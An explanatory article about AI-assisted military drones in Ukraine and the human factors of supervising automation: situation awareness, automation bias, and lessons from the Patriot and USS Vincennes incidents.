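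Colonel Yurii Cherevashchenko, a deputy commander of Ukraine's air force, is more cautious. In Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*, he says Russia has given its jet-powered Geran-4 machine vision that can recognise and track targets, but that it is difficult to assess how much Russia uses AI. In late September a jet-powered drone hit a locomotive in the Odesa region and killed two railway workers. The attack fits Beskrestnov's description, but the hit alone does not show how the drone found the locomotive.

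Ukrainians describe their own drones differently. Zhluktenko says in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* that all systems now on the battlefield "largely" have a human in the loop. The Ukrainian arms makers' council told RBC-Ukraine's *Год до войны без людей?* in October 2026 that in most combat systems an algorithm handles detection and a commander or operator makes the final decision to fire. Both statements allow for exceptions. In the RBC-Ukraine article, President Zelensky also warns that AI as well as people may be making battlefield decisions next year.

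There is at least one claimed exception. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) relays what Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut roughly two years earlier. The drones entered a set area, lost contact with their operator, searched for targets and decided to attack. The developers say there were destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers in the area afterwards. Many weapons were firing there, so this is weak evidence that the drones were responsible. The technology has not been widely used since.

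How long-range drones are guided at the end of an attack is less certain. The aviation expert Kostiantyn Kryvolap infers in 24 Канал's *Бьют на 2000 километров* that AI guides all of Ukraine's long-range drones at the end of their flight, because Starlink does not work over Russia and a stable link is extremely hard to keep. Even if he is right, the software may only be steering towards a building that a person chose from a satellite picture. Iryna Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian drone and missile maker Fire Point, describes roughly this to UNN. Her company's software compares the camera's view with a map for the final correction, and she believes a person should make the final decision.

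UNN's other experts disagree about what happens after contact is lost, partly because they mean different things by "choosing" a target. One says that if contact fails after an operator has guided a drone to the target area, the drone starts to search for the target and identify it by itself. Another says AI cannot yet decide which vehicle to hunt, and can only find the object that best matches a stored image and fly towards it. But if the stored image shows a type of tank and three such tanks are in the field, the drone chooses one of them by flying to the best match. Under the American definition, a drone that did this would be autonomous unless an operator had selected those particular tanks as a group.

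Some drones in use in 2026 very probably choose their final target without contact with an operator. The evidence is strongest for a few Russian types, and claims that such drones are common rest on statements by Ukrainian officials. With these drones, the last human decision can come at launch. One of UNN's experts worries that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could make an error on the way that endangers civilians or its own side. At 150 kilometres an hour, that flight takes 80 minutes, in which a person could walk seven kilometres.

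## Attention and awareness when the machine does the flying

While the radio link holds, an operator can call off an attack, take back the controls or redirect the drone, but first they have to notice that something is wrong. This takes situation awareness, which the American engineer Mica Endsley defined as having three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

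Suppose an operator is watching video from a drone circling over a road. The screen shows a parked truck, two men on foot, a battery at 40% and a weakening radio signal. Noticing all of this is the first level, perception. At the second level, comprehension, the operator realises that the truck is the supply truck another unit reported, and that the signal is weakening because the drone is passing behind a hill. At the third level, projection, the operator expects the men to reach the truck in about half a minute, when the signal will be at its weakest.

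A display can improve one level of situation awareness without improving another. Porat and colleagues tested a redesigned display that helped drone operators spot faults but not find the causes, so it improved their perception but not their comprehension.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic argument that automation can make an operator's job harder. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers think of the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the jobs nobody knew how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. This work is hard, and the operator no longer gets the everyday practice that would prepare them for it.

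The first step of the argument, that automation takes the easy work, is only half true of drones. Autopilots take over routine flying, but target lock takes over one of the hardest jobs an FPV pilot has, steering a shaky drone into a target. The operator still has to handle difficult cases, such as two similar trucks side by side or a truck that disappears behind smoke.

Second, skills fade without use. Experienced plant operators could move a process to a new setting with few actions, while beginners overshot and had to correct. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only watched for a long time becomes something like a beginner again, and has to take over just when the process is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. The same should happen to a drone pilot who has let software fly the last 400 metres of every attack for a year, but drone simulations last only hours, so they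 can't test this. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Ukraine may be in a similar position now. Most of its drones are still under full human control, so its pilots get plenty of practice, but pilots who start on automated drones will not.

The operator also has to check the machine's decisions. If designers installed a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge wrote, "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." This is plainly true of an autopilot that makes many corrections a second. For target recognition it depends on the distance, because an operator can easily check a box the software draws around a truck 50 metres away but has nothing to check it against when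 the object is too distant for a person to see.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a quadcopter has a damaged propeller, the autopilot may speed up a motor to keep the aircraft level. The picture stays steady, so the operator sees nothing wrong until the motor reaches its top speed and the drone falls. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a 2012 review of three fields that depend on technology, found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

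### Taking over after a failure

Endsley and Kiris tested the takeover problem in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). "Out of the loop" means that people have lost touch with what the system is doing. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions in a specialised field. When the expert system failed, people had to decide for themselves, and poor situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept.

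Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. Someone watching a program plan a route can follow along without thinking through every turn, as they would have to if they planned it themselves. If this is right, a drone operator may watch every second of the video and still be slow to take over.

This suggests that designers should automate only part of a task, so that the operator stays involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, examined such intermediate levels of automation in a control task. The idea is plausible and popular, but *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, a later paper, notes that few researchers had tested it systematically and that their results were mixed.

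Handovers are also hard because awareness takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that plant operators who ran a process by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Besides the current readings, they needed predictions and half-made plans, which they could only get by following the process for a while.

A drone operator may have only seconds to react when a target disappears from view. For example, smoke might hide a truck when a drone is 400 metres away and approaching at 25 metres a second. A pilot who has been steering all along already has the stick held slightly to the left against a crosswind, and she remembers a gate just to the right of the truck. A pilot who has been watching software steer has to notice that the software has lost the truck, take the controls, and discover the wind by drifting off course. If the drone swerves, he can't tell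 at first whether the cause is the wind, a fault or his own clumsy correction. If this takes him five seconds, the drone has covered 125 of the 400 metres.

Bainbridge's solution depends on how fast things go wrong. If a process can safely run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. If it fails within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If nobody can make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. Where stopping is cheap and simple, the machine should stop. The Blaze interceptor does this by destroying itself when it loses its link. An operator can have time to catch up while a drone circles safely, but not during its final dive.

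### Mode confusion

An operator who is watching closely may still not know what the drone is doing or will do next, a problem called mode confusion. Most automated aircraft have several modes, such as following a route, circling a point, tracking a target and returning home, and they sometimes switch between them without a command.

For example, a drone might be set to return home whenever its link fails for more than three seconds. The link fails for four seconds while the operator is reading a message, then comes back, and the picture looks much as it did before. The operator expects the drone to circle again and show the truck from the other side, but it is already on its way home. The drone is working as set, and the operator may understand the picture well but is wrong about what the drone is doing.

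SA Technologies, Endsley's company, lists a much-discussed possible case from aviation, the Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At an approach speed of 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended about four times as fast as they intended.

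Airlines work hard to teach pilots the order of these modes and the transitions between them, according to the aviation-safety magazine HindSight (2024), but pilots still sometimes fail to supervise the automation successfully. Drone operators also have to remember whether the drone in the air has an added target-lock module, since drones with and without one can look the same.

### Watching when little happens

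Most supervision is uneventful, and people are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could no longer keep their attention on a display where very little happened.

Drone operators usually have several things to do, which might keep them alert for longer. Researchers from the University of Central Florida and the US Air Force Research Laboratory tested this on 131 psychology students. Each student supervised four simulated drones for two hours and had about two small tasks a minute. In one task, software put red squares around what it classed as enemy tanks in a photograph, and the student had 20 seconds to check the squares and authorise or refuse a strike. Friendly and enemy tanks differed slightly in dimensions and gun barrel length. The software's recommendations were right 86.7% of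 the time for 67 of the students and 60% of the time for the other 64.

With the less reliable software, the students' accuracy on the tanks held up fairly well for 45 minutes and then fell for an hour. It was lowest between 90 and 105 minutes, when the drop from the first 15 minutes had an effect size of 2 (researchers consider 0.8 large). Accuracy recovered in the last 15 minutes, perhaps because the students could see on the map that the drones were nearly finished. With the more reliable software, the worst drop was about half as large and ended sooner. Accuracy on an easier task, counting green diamonds, held up better in the second hour.

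The students' attention held for longer than the half-hour rule suggests, but not for two hours. The exact timing of the decline is less certain because each quarter-hour contained only seven to nine images of each kind. On the diamonds, both groups did worse in the same two early quarter-hours, which suggests that some images were harder. The two groups rated their workload at 32 and 40 out of 100, so they weren't overworked. Their ratings of how engaged they felt fell sharply, so they were probably bored.

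*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) tested operators in a four-hour simulation that required their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time and became less able to keep their attention on the task as the hours passed. Surprisingly, their reaction times generally became shorter. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session. The runner-up finished only 1% behind the winner by turning his attention back to the screen at intervals, just often enough to give input when it was needed.

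This is good evidence that a distracted operator can still do well if events can wait until the next look, but many events in an attack can't. An operator who looks at the screen for ten seconds every two minutes will completely miss nearly four out of five events that last 16 seconds. Switching attention therefore makes sense during a long flight to the target area but would be reckless once an attack has begun.

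*Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control* (2010), an MIT thesis that appears to draw on the same experiment, adds that people with more video-game experience were worse at destroying hostile targets. It also finds that the bored operators did better in some ways and worse in others than operators in an earlier experiment with a moderate workload.

To test alerts as a remedy for distraction, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012), in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, had each participant do one four-hour session with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed useful for people who were distracted for long periods, but possibly unsuitable for those who could stay focused unaided. An army that gives everyone the same alerts may therefore be interrupting operators who are already paying attention.

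### What the camera leaves out

Even an alert operator on the ground sees only what the drone sends, which is a flat picture and some numbers. The operator can't feel a vibration, hear an engine change or look out of a side window, as a pilot on board can, and has to guess at everything outside the frame.

Zooming in makes this worse. When the operator narrows the view from 90 degrees to five, an adult 400 metres away grows from about three pixels tall to about 65, which may be enough to show a rifle. But the strip of ground in the picture shrinks from 800 metres wide to 35. With the truck in the middle, the operator can see about 17 metres to either side. Somebody 24 metres from the truck, who could still walk to it before the drone hits, may be outside the picture when the operator marks the truck.

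Tracking software can narrow the view further by keeping the camera pointed at the target. This is convenient, but the operator no longer looks around as they would when searching by hand. A second drone with a wider view helps if someone is watching its picture too.

### Touch signals

One remedy is to use another sense to tell operators about things they can't see. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tried this with a vest containing 40 small vibrating motors. Eighteen students and research staff at Cranfield University in England monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles or drones converged on theirs, and the vest vibrated at a point on the body that indicated each one's direction. For the drone, vibrations on the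 front of the vest also showed whether the hazard was above or below.

People did this with screens alone, with the vest alone and with both. After each trial they rated how demanding the situation was, how much attention they had for it and how well they understood it. The awareness score adds the ratings for attention and understanding and subtracts those for demand. These are the average scores:

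| What people had | Car | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| Vest only, screens off | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Screens and vest | 25.5 | 21.5 |

Across both vehicles, the vest raised the score whether people used it with the screens (effect size 0.80) or without them (0.77). Workload ratings did not differ significantly, but an experiment with 18 people was unlikely to detect a modest difference.

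Oddly, people who couldn't see anything rated their awareness higher than people who could. This may be partly because the score goes up when a situation feels less demanding, and a few taps on the back demand less than four moving pictures. The screens were also at a disadvantage on the drone because they showed the views ahead, behind, above and below, but not to the sides. If each camera covered 120 degrees, as in the car version, there was a 60-degree gap on each side at the drone's own height. The vest had no such gaps because the simulation had the position of every hazard. A real vest could warn only of hazards the drone's sensors had detected.

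A more basic problem is that people's ratings of their own awareness don't measure it. An operator who has missed a drone doesn't know it, and may feel well informed. The usual way to measure awareness is to freeze a simulation, blank the screens and ask people what was where. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which such questions captured what people knew, while ratings followed their confidence more closely. Their own participants said aloud how many hazards there were, where they came from and in what order, but the paper doesn't report how often the answers were right, which would be much better evidence than the ratings. So far, the evidence shows only that the vest makes people feel more aware, which could be dangerous if they aren't.

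### Eye-tracking support

Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, measured performance instead. They recruited 25 students, mostly in officer training, to command a simulated mission in which three semi-autonomous drones searched for missiles along a convoy's route. An eye tracker followed each commander's gaze on the main map display. When an important change occurred, such as the loss of a drone, the display drew attention to it only if the commander hadn't looked at it within three seconds. The alert was a message, a change of colour or a flashing box.

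Commanders did significantly better with the cues on a score that combined the convoy's survival, the time taken and the reporting of late strikes. But the improvement appeared only in those who did the mission without cues first. Those who had the cues first did about equally well both times. Jei and colleagues suggest that the cues help most once people know the task.

A simpler explanation would also fit the results: practice and the cues each improve the score by about the same amount. People who get the cues on their second attempt would then improve a lot, because they gain from both at once, while the scores of people who get the cues on their first attempt would stay level, because losing the cues cancels the gain from practice. If so, the cues do help beginners, by about as much as one practice run.

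The cues did not help commanders get back to work faster after an interruption. The median time to a first decision in the harder cases fell from 11 seconds to 7, but the difference was well within what chance could produce, and in the simple cases the median rose from 4 seconds to 5. Most participants (88%) said they hadn't noticed the cues, which suggests that the cues didn't annoy them but also makes it harder to say how the cues worked. The system can also only point out changes that the software has recognised as important, and a commander who is looking at another screen will miss a flashing box.

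### From the simulator to combat

In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) had five professional military helicopter pilots, with an average of 2,265 flight hours, direct up to seven drones from a simulated attack helicopter. The pilots were occasionally messaged to look at a particular drone on the map, and cameras measured how long their eyes took to find it. The median time was 0.48 seconds with two drones and 0.67 seconds with seven, but with so few pilots, none of the differences was statistically significant.

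The mistakes were more informative than the averages. A pilot who had lost track of a drone often looked first at a different one, typically one he had used recently, and then at the right one. The error lasted a fraction of a second, so he probably would not have reported it in a questionnaire. However, the method covers only a small part of awareness, because a pilot can know exactly where a drone is without knowing what it is about to do.

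Professionals have the same limits of vision and attention as students, so the failures seen in students probably happen in combat too, but the numbers are much less likely to carry over. Nobody dies in a simulator if an operator authorises a strike on a friendly tank, and the students knew they could go home after a few hours. A real operator has stronger reasons to stay alert, but may also be frightened or short of sleep. Real crews may get breaks that experiments don't allow, or may have to work longer shifts than an ethics committee would approve for an experiment. Laboratory results could therefore overstate or understate how well real operators perform.

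Experience doesn't make the problem go away. The operators who were slow to notice a straying aircraft in Porat and colleagues' test were all experienced.

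## When operators trust the machine too much or too little

An operator who notices everything on the screen still has to decide how much of it to believe. If a drone's recognition software labels a vehicle an enemy truck, but it looks to the operator like a farmer's lorry, she has to choose between the label and her own reading of the image.

People can get this choice wrong by trusting the machine too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It includes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system failed to report it. An operator who attacks the farmer's lorry because the software boxed it makes an error of commission. If the software boxes three enemy trucks but not the ambulance parked between them, an operator who looks only at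 the boxes may make an error of omission.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgement. An operator who once saw the software label a haystack as a tank may ignore its later identifications, even though it recognises tanks better than he does.

The aim is calibrated trust, which means trusting the system more in conditions where it is more reliable. An operator with calibrated trust might accept the software's label at midday over open fields but check the same label carefully at dusk near a village. An operator whose trust is always moderate will trust the software too little at midday and too much at dusk.

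### When to change your mind

In a simple case, probability theory shows how much trust a system's accuracy warrants. Suppose an operator and the software independently judge whether a vehicle is enemy or civilian, and both possibilities are equally likely beforehand. Each is as accurate with enemy vehicles as with civilian ones. The operator is right with probability *p* and the software with probability *q*.

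If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The operator is right and the software wrong with probability *p*(1 − *q*), and the reverse happens with probability (1 − *p*)*q*. After a disagreement, the chance that the operator's first answer is right is therefore

*p*(1 − *q*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*].

This is below one half whenever *q* is larger than *p*. The operator should switch only if the software is right more often than she is.

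Suppose an operator is right 72% of the time and the software disagrees with her. If the software is right half the time, the formula puts her chance of being right at 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.14) = 72%. This is the same as before the disagreement, so she should keep her answer. If the software is right 90% of the time, her chance falls to 0.072 ÷ (0.072 + 0.252), or about 22%, and she should switch. The table also shows how sure she can be when the software agrees with her.

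| Software is right | Chance her first answer is right if the software disagrees | Chance it is right if the software agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 72% | 72% |
| 60% | 63% | 79% |
| 72% | 50% | 87% |
| 80% | 39% | 91% |
| 90% | 22% | 96% |

The rule for switching still holds if the operator and the software tend to make the same mistakes, because when they disagree, only one can be right, and it is more often the one with the better record. But the percentages in the table would change. If both tend to mistake the same kind of lorry for a missile launcher, their agreement is weaker evidence than the right-hand column indicates.

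The assumption of equal odds matters more. When real targets are rare, even accurate software produces many false alarms, so an operator needs stronger evidence before believing something is an enemy.

The rule also covers only what to believe, not whether to fire. Suppose an army regards killing one civilian as nine times as bad as letting one enemy go. It should then fire only when the chance that the target is an enemy exceeds 90%. If the operator says "civilian" and the 90% accurate software says "enemy", the chance of an enemy is 78%. She should believe the vehicle is probably an enemy but still hold fire.

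Operators rarely know how accurate the software is or how accurate they are themselves. The software's accuracy figure may come from tests in better weather, and an operator's accuracy depends on how clear the picture is. She might be right 95% of the time at 50 metres but do little better than guessing at 400.

### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested what people do when the advice is random and they don't know it. In their first experiment, 135 students each took part in 12 simulated drone missions. On each mission, the student saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to remember which it had been.

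The student answered and rated their confidence. A humanoid robot then gave its opinion, and the student answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot agreed with the student on half the missions and disagreed on the rest, regardless of who was right. It had said when it introduced itself that it could be wrong, and it had told students that the final decision was theirs. To make the students take the task seriously, the researchers showed them photographs of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

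The students' first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answers in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than guessing. They also changed their minds about whether to fire in 61.9% of these cases. When the robot agreed, they almost always kept their answers.

Participants would have done much better if they had ignored the robot, but they did not follow it blindly. They were more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a right one. If their first answers were as accurate on these missions as on the rest, they reversed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They were also less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

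It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen, so the researchers varied how human it seemed in a second experiment, with 423 American adults online. Participants reversed their answers in 67.3% of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. They reversed 65.1% of the time when a plain machine gave its verdicts in a text box, against 67.9% with the humanoid. The plain machine is more relevant to drones, whose software usually shows a box and a label rather than a face.

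The averages in the second experiment are slightly odd. If people had reversed 67.3% of their answers regardless of which were right, their accuracy would have been about 45%. Their actual accuracy was lower, which suggests that they gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, but the researchers found the opposite with their statistical model. The advice clearly did harm, but how much is less certain.

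Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and it was, given the robot's real accuracy. But people may have reasoned well from a wrong belief about the robot. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, so it made sense for them to switch to its answer. Those who reversed their answers had also been less confident in them (about 50 out of 100) than those who kept theirs (about 67).

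They had little chance to correct the belief, because nobody told them which answers were right. Their main clue was how often the robot disagreed with them. A robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with a typical student from the first experiment on about four missions out of 12, and this one disagreed on six. Few people would draw a conclusion from two extra disagreements. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people assume a machine is competent until they learn otherwise. That assumption could be dangerous if, for example, a drone is flying over snow with software that learned to recognise trucks from summer photographs.

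Random advice also did harm when it agreed with people's answers. Their confidence rose by about 16 points after the robot confirmed an answer, although agreement from a random source is no evidence that the answer is right, as the first row of the table shows. An operator might lose doubts about a target this way, with no disagreement to draw attention to the software.

None of this gives a rate of automation bias for drone operators. Holbrook and colleagues' task tested memory for a symbol, and they warn that it was not meant to model how the military classifies images or identifies targets. An operator can often look at the vehicle again, zoom in or ask another unit, and so probably depends less on advice. But the participants were in no danger, and the researchers suspect that stress would make people trust machines more.

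### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to military work. They recruited 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wings and tail.

After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and some of the features partly or completely hidden. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, regardless of how they had described the adviser.

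People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Holbrook and colleagues found much higher rates, but they counted only cases where the advice contradicted the person's answer. Advice that is right half the time will contradict a person's answer about half the time, so if people rarely changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they changed their answers in roughly 46% of disagreements.

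Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how reliance on AI varies with what people know about it. They combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that people with the lowest scores switched in 20% of rounds with AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% for people with more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. In their view, beginners are wary of AI, people with a little background trust it too readily, and people with a lot of background know when to question it.

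The curve measures how often people switched to follow advice, whether it was good or bad, which isn't the same as automation bias. Many of them also needed advice. In practice rounds without a time limit, the average person got 2.65 out of five right, or 53%. Someone that close to guessing should accept help from almost any competent adviser.

The direction of the switches is better evidence. When AI advice prompted people with low practice scores to switch answers, those who knew least about AI switched to the right one about half the time, compared with nearly 70% of the time for those who knew most. This looks like calibrated trust, though people who know a lot about AI may also be more careful in general. The top of the curve is also based on few people, because three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a scale from zero to one. And because the study compared different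 people at one time, it can't show that a course on AI would move anyone along the curve.

Less skilled people relied on the AI more, which is consistent with the switching rule. Those who got every practice round wrong switched to follow the AI more than 25% of the time, while those with perfect practice scores did so 18% of the time.

### The West Point cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested whether soldiers behave differently by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The study compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

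In the easier rounds with AI advice, people could check the aircraft's features for themselves. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% and the public in 45.1%. The researchers concluded that cadets were less prone to automation bias but no less prone to algorithm aversion.

These percentages are easy to misread. They are based on 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 cadet trials should have had AI advice, right or wrong. The 516 trials therefore appear to include some in which the advice was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. When the researchers analysed only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the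 public 18.2%. Both figures are about twice the published headline rates, and the cadets still did better.

The figures for rejecting correct advice have a more serious problem. The researchers counted a rejection whenever someone didn't switch after correct advice, which seems to include people who already had the right answer. Suppose the advice was correct in 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, or half. The cadets kept their answers in 229 of these. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, about 199 of the 258 would have needed no correction, and only about 30 of the 229 "rejections" would be real. The similar percentages for cadets and the public are therefore little evidence of whether the two groups are equally averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

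The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the public. Under the switching rule, a cadet should change an answer only if the adviser is right more than 77% of the time, while for a member of the public the threshold is 52%. Cadets should therefore follow wrong advice less often even if they think about AI as everyone else does. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably didn't remove all of the effect of skill. Some people in the public sample may also have clicked through the survey carelessly, which would lower their practice scores and add pointless switches.

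The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, by which time many people had used AI chatbots. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and the average person still knows little about AI. They are right about identifying aircraft, but the experiment measured willingness to accept a machine's advice. Three years of getting both useful and invented answers from chatbots could have raised or lowered that willingness. A new survey of the public would settle the matter.

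The cadets' response to the descriptions is the most convincing sign that they were better calibrated. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether it was an AI or a person made almost no difference to them. The public switched in 11.7% and 11.4% of cases, respectively, so they seem to have ignored the description of testing. Cadets also doubted that AI is generally more accurate than people, while more of the public agreed than disagreed with that claim.

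But the adviser described as tested was no more accurate than the one described as untested. The cadets responded sensibly to the description, but it was no guide to the quality of the advice. Real operators also depend on what other people, who may include the manufacturer, say about the software.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. Nobody tested the cadets before and after their training. Horowitz told Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment also tested only errors of commission, so it can't show whether cadets would notice an ambulance that the software had failed to box.

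### Patriot in 2003

The best-known military case of automation bias involves Patriot, a US Army air-defence system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode, the system identifies and ranks threats, and a person orders each attack. In automatic mode, it attacks unless a person stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote for the think tank CNAS in 2017 that it was one of the first American battlefield systems that could use lethal force with little human oversight.

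During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriots apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. They also shot down an American and a British fighter, killing three aircrew. A Patriot system mistakenly tracked a third fighter, which survived and bombed a radar in response. A U.S. Army Research Laboratory report says that 18% of engagements were attacks on friendly aircraft, a rate it calls unacceptable. This figure matches two aircraft out of 11 targets.

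A person approved at least some of the attacks that caused these deaths, so they cannot all be blamed on automatic fire. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) report in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the incidents, and that an operator confirmed the attack on an aircraft the system had misidentified.

They trace the operators' trust to the way the Army used the system. Official guidance made automatic mode the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Training consisted largely of repetitive drills, with little practice in judgement. Patriot also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Operators learned to react quickly, attack early and trust the system without question. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) also describes the loss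 of skill that Bainbridge predicted. After training mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, officers had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft.

However, even a sceptical crew might have struggled, because its main source of information about an approaching aircraft was the system that had misidentified it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, investigated the incidents. According to MIT Technology Review, it found that the equipment for telling friend from foe "performed very poorly" and that Patriot crews had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking friendly aircraft.

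The switching rule assumes that the crew member and the system judge each target separately. A crew member who sees only the system's label has no separate opinion, so his approval adds no information. Telling him to trust the system less wouldn't help him work out which targets to spare. He could only fire less often, which would risk letting missiles through, since some of the targets really were missiles.

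SpaceNews reports that the Board concluded Patriot had too much autonomy and wanted troops to have a bigger part in choosing targets. This would help only if the troops also had better information. A drone operator who approves a distant 11-pixel truck as a target because the software has drawn a box around it is in much the same position as the Patriot crews, even if she has full authority to refuse.

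### The Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis system, a naval air-defence system with functions much like Patriot's, was working correctly.

The airliner was climbing on a civilian route at well below a fighter's speed. The crew believed it was descending towards the ship at a fighter's speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' report on the Navy's investigation, *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* points out that the correct data were on the ship's screens, and that at least one other American ship nearby had the same data and understood them. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* names the USS Sides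 as a ship that drew the right conclusion, its crew having decided that the aircraft was not a threat seconds before the Vincennes fired. It adds that several people on the Vincennes reported an identification code associated with Iranian F-14s, although the recorded data showed a civilian code throughout.

Researchers often pair Patriot with the Vincennes, which they treat as the opposite case, in which people overrode a machine that was right. Kahn and colleagues cite it in their West Point paper as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. The crew did in effect override a correct reading, but the reported findings describe people misreading the data rather than understanding and rejecting it. Someone who calls out "descending" while the altitude on the screen is rising probably thinks he is reporting what the computer shows, so telling him to trust the computer more would be useless.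 A large arrow beside the aircraft's symbol showing that it was climbing might have worked better.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and the Vincennes was already in a fight. The investigators attributed the mistakes to the "fog of war", according to the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. But the crew had the information they needed and still saw what they expected to see. The first official account in Washington repeated the crew's version and described the airliner as diving, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports.

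Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems and argue that the Navy had built its procedures around human judgement and the Army around the machine. An attack with Aegis involves several qualified sailors, who can identify an aircraft manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might fail. But it also instructed sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they couldn't get the correct reply, so a crew could be properly sceptical of its equipment and still be quick to fire.

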